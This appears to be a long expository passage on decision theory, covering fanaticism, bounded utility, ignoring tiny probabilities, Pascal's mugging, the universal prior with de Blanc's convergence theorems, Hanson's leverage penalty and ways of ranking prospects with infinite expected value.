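Wilkinson responds to people who find fanaticism absurd by arguing that intuitions about probability are unreliable. Studies have found, for example, that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Many people also rate an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These findings give us a reason to doubt the intuition that the woman's last ticket is worthless. But we have a similar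 reason to doubt the intuition that each swap is clearly worth making, because nobody can picture the difference between 10^4,000 years and 10^4,001.

Wilkinson relies more on an argument about remote events. Philosophers have long used ancient Egypt to criticize average utilitarianism, the view that a world is as good as the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On this view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their welfare affects whether the child would raise or lower the average. Egyptology seems obviously irrelevant to this decision. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* develops an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that people who reject fanaticism have the same problem.

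A planner could assign a world with x happy people a utility of x/(x + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A world with a million happy people then has a utility of 0.999001. A 99.9% chance of a larger population, however large, has an expected utility below 0.999, so she would prefer the million people for certain.

Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that a million happy people lived in ancient Egypt, and otherwise nobody did. The planner can choose between a plan that creates a trillion people if the Egyptians existed and a plan that creates a million people if they didn't.

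| | Egyptians existed (99.9%) | No Egyptians (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large plan creates | 1 trillion | 0 |
| Small plan creates | 0 | 1 million |
| World total with large plan | 1 trillion + 1 million | 0 |
| World total with small plan | 1 million | 1 million |

If she considers only the people she might create, the large plan is far better, since it offers a million times as many people with 999 times the probability. But if she considers the whole world, the small plan guarantees a total of a million people, while the large one gives a 99.9% chance of more, so she picks the small plan. The Egyptians' possible existence reverses her choice, even though she can't affect them.

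The example is contrived, because the large plan has to succeed in exactly the cases where the Egyptians existed. But if betterness is transitive, every theory that rejects fanaticism has a pair of options like this. Bounded value also causes problems in simpler cases. If enough wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the value of the universe may already be close to its upper bound. Greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then add almost no value, which Beckstead and Thomas find implausible.

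This argument relies on separability, which is also a problem for fanatics. As the example of Saturn and Jupiter showed, separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if people matter equally wherever they live. Russell therefore thinks the general argument is unsound. But he also shows that a version of separability restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism.

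A small case illustrates his proof. A planner can create a million people for certain or take a 1/4 chance of creating 5 million. A distant galaxy contains 0, 1, 2 or 3 million people, with equal probability, and the gamble succeeds only if that galaxy is empty.

| People in the distant galaxy | Total with the certain million | Total with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | 1 million |
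| 2 million | 3 million | 2 million |
| 3 million | 4 million | 3 million |

The certain million leads to a total of 1, 2, 3 or 4 million people, with a 1/4 chance of each. The gamble leads to 1, 2, 3 or 5 million with the same chances, so it is better by stochastic dominance. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant, the gamble is also better when that galaxy is left out. By the same reasoning, with a million possible cases instead of four, a one-in-a-million chance of just over a trillion people is better than a million people for certain.

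This version is much more convincing, because its premises are consistent and it doesn't assume expected utility theory. But it is hard to explain why distant events should be irrelevant when there are finitely many possibilities but not when there are infinitely many. Russell leaves this open, and thinks that if separability is false in general, we should be less confident in our intuitions about particular cases. Wilkinson maintains that the premises of an Egyptology argument can survive Russell's objections if stated carefully.

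The disagreement resembles the one about the sure-thing principle. Anyone who accepts Goodsell's restriction of that principle to questions with finitely many answers has little reason to object to a similar restriction on separability. People who reject unbounded utility because of Lin's losses will probably find both restrictions arbitrary.

Another way to avoid the problem is to set separate ceilings on the value of nearby events and the value of distant events, then add the two. Distant events then never affect which local option is better, even when there are infinitely many possibilities. But the value in a galaxy can approach its ceiling, so moving people from one galaxy to another can make the world better or worse even if their lives stay the same.

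### The Indus Valley

The argument that Wilkinson considers most compelling uses remote events in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less than they do about Egypt. If fanaticism is false, then in some cases a risky option is no better than a safe one. Suppose a planner faces such a case, and that events in the Indus Valley might have been extremely good or extremely bad. With the right kind of uncertainty about those events, the risky option becomes better overall by stochastic dominance. Unlike in the Egyptian case, the option's success doesn't have to be correlated with past events.

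The planner could spend years finding out what happened. If facts about the past that she knows for certain make no difference to her choice, then whatever she discovers, she will conclude that the risky option is no better than the safe one. So she now prefers the risky option even though she knows she would stop preferring it if she learned more. Wilkinson thinks accepting this is far more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

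But Russell points out that fanatics do the same thing. Lin, for example, preferred the stranger's offer to her own St Petersburg ticket, although she could have known that she would turn the offer down once she learned what his ticket paid, whatever the amount. If it is irrational for someone to prefer an option they know they would not prefer after learning more, then Lin is irrational too, and so is any fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance. Wilkinson's premises therefore contradict each other, and the argument fails.

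### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility is the most natural way to be timid. Suppose the woman on her deathbed values x years of life at x/(x + 1,000), the function the planner used for people. She makes six swaps, which gives her a 99.4% chance of a million years, and then stops. This seems like an excellent result, but she would now turn down any number of years, even 10^50,000, if getting them meant multiplying her chance of survival by 0.999 once more.

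Where she stops depends on the 1,000 in the formula, which is the number of years that gets her halfway to the ceiling. If it were a million, she would make nine swaps and try for a billion years. Both functions avoid fanaticism, and the arguments against fanaticism don't favor either one. Choosing between them requires a view about how much more life, or how many more people, would still be worth having.

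A ceiling also affects ordinary gambles such as coin flips. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first pays 10^10 years of happy life on heads and costs an hour of misery on tails. The second pays 10^80 years on heads and costs an hour and one second on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs 70 more orders of magnitude of happy life.

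Limiting how bad things can get has even stranger results. Suppose x years of torture have a utility of −x/(x + 1,000). A million years of torture for certain then has a utility of −0.999001, while a 99.9% chance of any longer period has an expected utility above −0.999. The agent would therefore choose a 99.9% chance of 10^50,000 years of torture over a certain million years. Extra years of torture don't seem to become less bad as they add up, so a lower bound on utility is harder to defend than an upper bound.

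A ceiling on utility doesn't rule out favouring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was wonderful but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. The government can choose a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the official history is true, or one that benefits just a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that benefits to everyone add almost nothing. Bounded utility can therefore favour the second policy, even though a conspiracy is unlikely.

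Some bounded utility functions make known facts about the past irrelevant. In an example of Russell's, a world with n happy people has a utility of −2^(−n), so an empty world has a utility of −1, a world with one person has −1/2, a world with two has −1/4, and no number of people brings the utility to 0. Ten additional people in ancient Egypt would divide every utility by 1,024, which doesn't change the order of any options.

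The problem arises when we include unhappy people. If each unhappy life cancels out one happy life, a world with ten unhappy people has a utility of −1,024, and a world with thirty has about −1 billion. Utility is bounded above but not below, so even a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome can outweigh any other loss. Russell proves that this kind of problem is general. Given the ordinary sure-thing principle, stochastic dominance and some weaker assumptions, anyone who treats known remote facts as irrelevant must be fanatical about very good outcomes, very bad outcomes or both.

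Even people who believe in a ceiling may find it hard to act accordingly, because they probably aren't certain of it. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent who is unsure which theory of value is true. Each theory she takes seriously ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and so does she. She also follows the theories whenever they all agree. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

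u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive. If even one of these functions is unbounded, so is the sum, however small the weight. A slight doubt about the ceiling therefore makes her a fanatic, just as a slight doubt about the bank's limit makes the St Petersburg game infinitely valuable again. She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most likely, but then she has to ignore every other theory, even when her favourite is indifferent and all the others agree.

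### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested a simpler solution, treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends a version of this rule, calls it Nicolausian discounting. It keeps utility unbounded but ignores any outcome whose probability is below some threshold.

People who take small everyday risks aren't following this rule, though they may seem to be. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, remarks that it would be unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. People who walk to the shops still look before they cross the road, so they are judging the risk worth taking, not treating it as zero.

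Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000. The woman on her deathbed then makes 9,205 swaps, leaving her with a ticket that works about one time in 10,000. She will almost certainly die that night, as she would after all 50,000 swaps. She also refuses the next swap, though it is as good a bargain as the ones before it. A threshold of one in 100 would stop her after 4,602 swaps, but she would still almost certainly die, and that threshold would also mean ignoring a 1 in 200 chance of dying during surgery.

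Wherever the threshold is set, an agent who follows the rule would rather create one person with a probability just above it than 10^80 people with a probability just below it. Beckstead and Thomas see no way to set a threshold that rules out all the objectionable long shots and nothing else, though they suggest a vague threshold might make the problem less severe.

The rule's result also depends on how we group outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten happy years with probability 1/2. If this counts as one outcome, its probability is far above the threshold. But those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If we list these separately, the woman must ignore all of them under the rule, and so be indifferent to a 50% chance of ten more years. If a lifespan is random between zero and one year, every exact length has a probability of zero, so the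 rule excludes every outcome.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extremes of a prospect instead of its improbable outcomes. In this version, which they call tail discounting, an agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a small share of the probability at each end, say one in 10,000. She ranks prospects by the expected value of what is left, and uses the extremes only to break ties. How finely she divides up the ten happy years no longer matters, because they make up the same half of the probability either way.

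Tail discounting gives sensible prices for the St Petersburg game. The game is worth about $10 with a cutoff of one in 1,000 and about $20 with a cutoff of one in a million. But the woman on her deathbed still stops at the same point, and the odd comparisons near the threshold remain.

Ignoring small probabilities causes a further problem when choices are repeated. Suppose an agent ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000, and someone offers her a dollar to take a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. She takes the dollar. If she accepts the same offer 20,000 times, she has a 63% chance of dying for at most $20,000, which she would have refused as a single package.

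She could instead judge the whole series of choices at once. But she usually doesn't know how many similar choices she will face, and it isn't clear where a series begins and ends. If the series includes every risk she will ever take, hardly any risk is small enough to ignore. If she judges each choice separately, anyone who can split a large risk into small ones can get her to accept the large one.

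One can also split a single gamble into stages. Suppose the agent has a ticket that wins a vast prize if two things happen, one with probability 1/100 and the other with probability 1/200. Her overall chance is 1 in 20,000, which is small enough for her to ignore, so she will sell the ticket for a cent. If the first event then occurs, the ticket has a 1 in 200 chance of winning, and she will pay $1,000 to get it back. An agent who plans ahead can foresee this and refuse to sell, but only because she expects to care later about a prize she now ignores. Russell notes that theories of this kind violate even the finite sure-thing principle, so they allow regret and a negative value of information in simple cases.

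The rule may also exclude less than its supporters want. According to a summary of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen accepts that the rule protects us from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in exchange for a small payment. But she argues that it doesn't defeat longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. What the rule excludes depends largely on which actions we consider together. For example, one donor may have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction, while the whole effort she contributes to has a one-in-100 chance. A rule that ignores chances below one in 10,000 would exclude her donation but not the effort.

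## Simulated people and the universal prior

The woman on her deathbed knew the exact probability that each ticket would work. Real offers don't come with probabilities, so an agent also needs a rule for how much to believe a strange promise. The best-known formal rule assigns higher probability to claims that a shorter computer program can describe. Combined with unbounded utility, this rule can make the expected value of every act infinite or undefined.

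### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger says that if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. He claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he can use the much larger computer that runs it.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation.

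- 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

Even the third number has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

The victim is almost sure that the stranger is lying. Suppose the probability she gives to his telling the truth is a decimal point, followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability barely changes it, so if she maximizes the expected number of lives saved, she pays. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he couldn't find a principled reason for refusing. He worried that an AI built to follow expected utility calculations literally would also have no principled reason to refuse.

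Several commenters on the post replied that the stranger might just as well kill the people if she does pay, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. People carry out their threats at least slightly more often than they do the reverse, and any difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else she cares about.

Another reply is that there can't be 3↑↑↑↑3 different people, because a human brain has only finitely many possible states. Nearly all the victims would be exact copies, and perhaps a thousand identical lives matter no more than one. If so, the total value of human lives has a ceiling. The stranger could still threaten some other kind of harm, unless the value of everything else has a ceiling too.

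In *Pascal's mugging*, Nick Bostrom (2009) tells the story without a simulation. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times its contents. At first, Pascal thinks larger promises are less likely to be kept. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the money and a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times.

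Then the mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger now only has to name a large enough reward. He offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for Pascal's wallet. Pascal hands it over because the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation and the wallet is worth only one.

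Pascal could have kept lowering his probability. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the problem, because it is easy to give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10^18 chance of having such powers. With numbers like 10^(10^100), it is much less clear that any sensible rule would lower the probability fast enough. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* needs no magic, only plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

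### Short programs for enormous populations

The universal prior, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is a probability distribution over all computable worlds that gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. Each extra bit in a world's program halves its weight, so 20 extra bits make a world about a million times less likely. A small amount of evidence can overcome a penalty of this size. For example, anyone who records 20 coin flips ends up believing in a sequence that had about a one-in-a-million chance.

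The difficulty is that a program can compute a number without containing its digits. Suppose the instruction "raise 2 to the power of the current number" takes ten bits. A program starts with 2, follows this instruction one or more times, and then simulates that many people. If a program of n bits has weight 2^−n, we get the following:

| Instructions | Bits | Weight | People | Weight × people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
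| 1 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 in a million | 16 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 in a billion | 65,536 | 0.00006 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 in a trillion | 10^19,728 | 10^19,716 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 in a quadrillion | a number with over 10^19,727 digits | almost as many digits |

Weighting by simplicity limits the stakes in the first three rows but makes almost no difference from the fourth row on, because each new instruction divides the weight by 1,024 while the population becomes 2 to the power of the previous population.

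A realistic program would also have to describe physics, human minds and the stranger's powers. If that takes a million bits, every weight in the table falls by a factor of about 10^301,030. The fourth row is then negligible, but the fifth is still enormous.

The stranger talks about simulations because the physics of our own world may limit how many people it can hold, while a simulation is limited only by the computer that runs it. The universal prior gives some weight to computers of every finite size.

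Penalizing programs for their running time or memory would solve the problem. Yudkowsky considered this and asked whether explanations that need more computing resources really are less likely. If they were, we should suspect that the galaxies are small lights painted on a backdrop, since that would take much less memory than real galaxies.

### De Blanc's theorems

Two theorems by the mathematician Peter de Blanc show that the toy prior's problem is general. The first, from *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007), concerns an agent who enters whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back each time. She has tried finitely many inputs so far. The theorem makes three assumptions.

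- She gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results she has seen.
- These probabilities never fall below some positive limit that a computer could calculate from the rule's program. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- Her utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

So the expected utility of any input she hasn't tried does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

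The proof uses a function B that grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it forever. Given a list of all possible programs, let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new input. If some computable function F did stay above B, we could write a program that looks up its own position p in the list and outputs F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as the output of program p, so F would not be above B at p, which is a contradiction.

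For each of these record outputs, we can construct a rule that reproduces all of the agent's past results and then gives an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value. The construction is mechanical, so a computable function limits how quickly the probabilities of these rules can shrink. B exceeds that function infinitely often, so infinitely many terms in the expected utility have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum can't converge.

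The theorem also shows that replacing 2^−n with a much harsher penalty for complexity, such as 1/(3↑↑↑n), does not help. That penalty is still computable, so B grows faster than the penalty shrinks.

The second theorem, from de Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, covers an agent who acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything she perceives. It applies to designs like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which chooses by comparing the expected utilities of different policies. Its assumptions about probability are similar to the first theorem's. It also assumes that some program can compute, from a finite stretch of perceptions, a minimum utility for the whole sequence, and that these minimums have no upper limit.

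Under these assumptions, every policy's expected utility is either plus infinity or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem. The simplest is to bound utility, and another is to consider fewer hypotheses. A third is to use a utility function that no computer can calculate. For example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions could be the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but it grows only in proportion to the program's length, while the program's probability halves with each added bit, so expected utility is finite. However, this function favors lives that are as difficult as possible to describe, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that.

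The last way to avoid the problem is to care about something other than perceptions. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, because it is like assuming that a man cares about his perception of his family and not about his family. A total utilitarian doesn't fit this assumption, since she cares about many people she will never perceive.

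Kaarel Hänni's informal notes, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, sketch how to extend the result to her. Consider a program that contains a complete record of everything the agent has observed so far. It then computes the number m↑↑↑m and simulates one long, happy human life that many times. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits, and the rest of the program takes some huge but fixed number of bits, C. Its weight is therefore

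2^−(C + log₂ m) = 2^−C/m.

The expected number of happy lives is 2^−C times the sum of (m↑↑↑m)/m over all m. The term for m = 2 is 4/2 = 2, and the term for m = 3 is a third of a power tower of 7.6 trillion threes. The sum is infinite, so the expected number is infinite however large C is. No past observation can rule out any of these worlds, because each of them reproduces all the observations.

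Hänni assumes that the value of identical lives adds up, so someone who counts copies only once can reject this version of the argument. The notes suggest that the argument would also work for other values, as long as a program could search for worlds with provably high utility and then create them. They don't settle how to search without simulating bad worlds.

### Why no mugger is needed

In Hänni's worlds, the happy lives happen whatever the agent does, so they drop out if she counts only the difference her act makes. But a program a few bits longer can make the number of lives depend on almost anything, such as whether she types a particular string of letters today, and then the differences between acts fail to converge too.

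The mugger therefore adds very little to the problem. An agent who never meets him faces the same infinite set of possibilities when she decides whether to have another cup of tea. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that this is worse than being mugged. An agent who is mugged can at least calculate that she should pay, though that answer is unpopular. She can't calculate an expected utility at all if the sum doesn't converge.

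An agent with limited computing power could stop after programs of a certain length, which would make every sum finite. A limit like this worked quite well in the St Petersburg game, because doubling the bank's funds added only a dollar to the expected value. Here, the longest programs she considers provide virtually the whole total, so her choices would depend on when she happened to stop calculating. The fourth row of the table dominates if she stops there, but no longer matters if she goes on to the fifth.

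An agent can use the universal prior to make good predictions even when this problem keeps her from using it to decide what to do. Suppose she is estimating the chance of rain. The chance of rain in any world is at most 1, so no world can add more than its own weight to her estimate. Weights shrink quickly as programs get longer, so she can safely ignore the long ones.

### Hanson's penalty

In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the size of the threat is a reason to doubt it. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives. Someone else must decide the fate of nearly all of them, so anyone should think it extremely unlikely that she is the one who decides. Yudkowsky later named this the leverage penalty.

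Suppose a world has weight w, and one person in it decides the fate of X people. Someone picked at random from that world has at most about a 1/X chance of being that person. The expected number of lives that depend on her in this way is then

w × (1/X) × X = w.

X cancels out, so if w is one in a billion, the threat is worth a billionth of a life, whether the stranger mentions a thousand people or 3↑↑↑↑3. For the worlds in the table, the total is 1/1,024 + 1/1,048,576 + … = 1/1,023, or about a thousandth of a life. Yudkowsky uses a looser limit of 100/X, which allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility and up to ten occasions when someone's fate is decided. This raises the total to about a tenth of a life.

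The penalty has to be combined with the complexity penalty. If the probability were exactly 1/X for every X, each offer to save X people would be worth one life in expectation, and the sum over all such offers would be infinite.

The penalty also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because it lowers the chance that a vast number of people depend on the agent, but not the chance that they exist. The expected number of people in Hänni's worlds is still infinite, so she has to compare acts by the difference they make. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky tentatively suggests dividing each world's weight among everything in it, so that a world with more people doesn't count for more in total. He says he is quite confused about what this weight would be.

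The penalty does much less against ordinary large numbers. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that their future depends on the 100 billion humans who have lived so far. Allowing for ten decisive occasions, the chance of being in such a position is

10 × 10^11/10^80 = 10^−68.

Overcoming this penalty takes only about 226 bits of evidence. The eyes send the brain roughly a million bits per second, so a look around the room is enough if hardly anyone else in the universe's history sees what people on Earth see. The penalty therefore gives no general reason to dismiss claims that people today can affect an enormous future. The evidence would be weaker if there were many simulations of Earth, because most people who saw such a room would not be on the real Earth.

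The penalty doesn't follow from the universal prior. The stranger can add that all his simulated people know they are powerless, so the victim can tell that she isn't one of them. Yudkowsky thought the penalty should apply even then, because if anyone anywhere has such power, the vast majority of minds are subject to it. Another comment on the original post objected that Solomonoff's method doesn't work this way. The method gives the stranger's situation far more than a 1/X chance, because a program that describes it needs to be only slightly longer. Yudkowsky's reasoning is a sensible way to think about one's place in the world, but it adds an assumption to the prior.

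### Strong evidence

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty can make someone impossible to convince. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of people, and the victim gives his claim a probability of one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky, and everyone on the street sees an image of him sitting at a keyboard behind it. She still thinks he is lying. Changing her mind would take about a googol (10^100) bits of evidence, more than anyone could take in over a lifetime. Long before she had that much evidence, she should conclude that her neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce a hallucination.

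The second example in *Pascal's Muggle* is more troubling because it involves no magic. A physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data perfectly. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex of minds. The penalty requires her colleague to reject them, because they imply that people on Earth could affect too many others.

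The penalty makes the victim's actions more sensible than her beliefs. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth. Her probability that he is then rises from 1/X to only about 10^9/X, but the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, so she hands over the five dollars. Her decision depends only on the strength of his evidence, so he gains nothing by naming a larger number.

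But she pays while still almost certain that he is lying, which made Yudkowsky uneasy. It doesn't help the physicist's colleague much either. In an ordinary thousand-dollar bet on whether dark energy could ever run that many minds, he would bet against it at almost any odds, despite excellent evidence that it could.

Yudkowsky says that if the sky really opened, he would conclude that he had been wrong to start with such a low probability. He admits that this is incoherent by the usual standards of probability theory, but defends it for reasoners who can't work out all the consequences of their own beliefs. He also insists that the evidence has to be real, because otherwise the stranger could ask him to imagine a hole in the sky, point out that it would persuade him, and demand the money now.

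A sensible person would probably behave this way, but it isn't yet a rule that an agent could follow. Yudkowsky couldn't find a better starting point than combining the two penalties, and he described the problem as wide open.

### Value that does not come as people

Hanson's argument depends on counting the people who might have been in the agent's position. One commenter on the original post replied that the stranger could instead threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. Pigs don't decide whether to hand over five dollars, so their number doesn't make the agent's position any less likely if she compares herself only with other decision-makers. Another commenter imagined a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

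Bostrom's version avoids the penalty in the same way. His mugger promises all 1,000 quadrillion happy days to Pascal himself, so Pascal's decision affects only his own life, which is not unusual.

One option in Hänni's notes is to say that only agents have moral worth. Everyone who mattered could then have been the one making the decision, so the penalty would apply. But whether pigs can suffer seems much more relevant to their moral worth than whether counting them causes problems for decision theory.

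Yudkowsky's alternative counts events instead of people. If one event has a unique influence on X others, a randomly chosen event has at most about a 100/X chance of being in that position. A pig's life and a long human life both consist of many events, so this version applies to the factory farm and Bostrom's happy days. It would also apply to the giant mind if that mind needs a correspondingly large number of events.

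This argument doesn't cover a threat to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3, an example from the same LessWrong discussion. If a single moment of experience can be bad without limit, counting moments doesn't limit how bad the outcome could be. To answer the threat, the agent has to claim that intensity has a maximum, or at least that more intense experiences need proportionately more events in the brain.

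The limit of 100/X also applies only when the total number of events is finite. Yudkowsky responds that if the problem arises only with infinity, perhaps infinity is to blame.

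## Ranking prospects whose expected value is infinite

Several philosophers instead blame the arithmetic, which has only one positive infinity and therefore ranks all prospects of infinite expected value equally. Other ways of comparing these prospects keep utility unbounded.

Three simple comparisons show how well each one works. The starting point is the St Petersburg game with prizes of 2^n units of utility, and the alternatives are:

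- **The game plus one unit.** Every prize is one unit larger.
- **A half chance of the game.** A second coin decides whether the player gets her prize or nothing.
- **The doubled game.** Every prize is twice as large.

All four prospects have infinite expected value, but the first and third alternatives are clearly better than the original game and the second is clearly worse. Ideally, a method would also show that the first is better by exactly one unit, the second is half as good, and the third is twice as good.

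Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future that has no expected value, much like the Pasadena game. Anyone who ranks acts only by the expected sum of value would have to accept that no real option is ever better than another. Several proposed extensions of expected value theory can't evaluate this distribution either, but Wilkinson finds that a strong enough extension can.

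### Adding up the differences

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares two options without calculating the expected value of either. For each state of the world, it multiplies the difference between the options' utilities by the state's probability. The sign of the sum of these products shows which option is better.

Adding one unit to every prize makes a difference of 1 in every state, so the expected difference is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With only a half chance of playing, the player loses a prize of 2^n with probability 1/2^(n+1), so each possible prize adds 1/2 to the expected loss, which is infinite. Doubling the prizes adds 2^n with probability 1/2^n, which is an infinite expected gain. The theory ranks all three pairs correctly, but it gives a useful measure of the difference only for the first pair, because the other two differences are infinite.

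The theory also requires both games to use the same coin. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* shows that it can't compare the Altadena game with the Pasadena game, or the St Petersburg game with its improved version, if each game has its own coin. Either coin can produce the much larger prize, so the differences add up to infinity in both directions. Matching each state of the first coin with the equally probable state of the second would allow a comparison, but if one coin is very slightly bent, no two states match and the theory again gives no answer.

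Meacham's solution lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares them place by place. The worst half of the St Petersburg outcomes pay 2, the next quarter pay 4, the next eighth pay 8, and so on. The improved game pays 3, 5 and 9 at the same places, so it is one unit better throughout, even if the two games use different coins. The half chance still comes out infinitely worse than the original game, and the doubled game infinitely better.

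Because this method always respects stochastic dominance, a bet that is fair for every possible prize can, oddly, make a game worse. Suppose the player can agree before the game to bet her prize, double or nothing, on a second coin. Like the swaps that turned S into T, this only replaces a 1/2 chance of the smallest prize with a 1/2 chance of nothing, so it lowers the game's value by one unit.

Suppose Ana has a ticket that pays double the original St Petersburg prize if the second coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while Ben's ticket does the opposite. If they split their winnings, each gets the original prize. Each ticket is one unit worse than the original game, so splitting makes both of them better off, even though neither minds risk. Meacham accepts this, and concludes that the average of two gambles must lie between them in value only when there are finitely many states.

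Meacham also replies to the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues, on which equivalent gambles can't all be valued equally. The theorem assumes that an agent who prefers neither of two gambles values them equally. Meacham thinks the agent may instead have no view about how they compare. If so, she can have no preference between A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer A to C. This blocks the proof, but it means giving up the idea that all prospects can be ranked on a single scale.

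### Long-run averages

Since the usual axioms allow the Pasadena game any finite value, Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, bases its value on the average payout over many plays. For an ordinary gamble, this average eventually settles at the expected value. In the Pasadena game, it never settles because rare, enormous payouts keep disturbing it. But after enough plays, the average is very likely to be close to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Easwaran calls such a number a weak expectation.

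Weak expectations don't help with the St Petersburg game. Its average payout after N plays is typically around log₂ N, which is about 10 units after a thousand plays and 20 after a million. This average keeps growing, as do those of the three alternatives, so none of the four prospects has a finite weak expectation.

It is also unclear why someone who will play only once should care about the long run. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

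### Background uncertainty

Stochastic dominance alone settles all three comparisons. The improved game and the doubled game are at least as likely as the original to reach any given level of utility, and more likely to reach some levels. The half chance is less likely than the original to reach any given level above zero. The principle doesn't measure the size of these differences, but it needs no infinite sums and doesn't depend on which coins the games use.

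Stochastic dominance doesn't settle most ordinary choices. For example, a 1/2 chance of 4 units has twice the expected value of 1 unit for certain, but neither option dominates the other, because the gamble could turn out better or worse than the certain unit. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that the principle settles many more choices for people who care about the total value of the world and are uncertain about the parts they can't affect.

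Suppose an agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world is spread evenly around zero, and each further unit away from zero is 10% less likely to be exceeded, in either direction. Take any low level, and let F be the chance that the world would fall below it if she did nothing. One unit for certain reduces this chance to 0.9F. The gamble reduces it to

½ × F + ½ × 0.9⁴ × F ≈ 0.83F.

So the gamble is safer in that it is less likely than the certain unit to leave the world below that level. It is also more likely to take the world above any high or intermediate level. The gamble therefore dominates the certain unit once she includes the rest of the world.

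If the gamble instead offers a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize, her chance of falling below a low level is at least 0.999999F, compared with 0.9F if she takes the certain unit. The gamble therefore doesn't dominate the certain unit, however large the prize, and stochastic dominance doesn't require her to take it. In this example, the same is true whenever the probability of winning the prize is below 10%.

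The same reasoning sets a finite threshold for the St Petersburg game. With this background uncertainty, the game dominates any certain payoff up to about 4.3 units, and she may turn it down for anything larger. If her uncertainty were ten times as wide, the threshold would be about 7 units.

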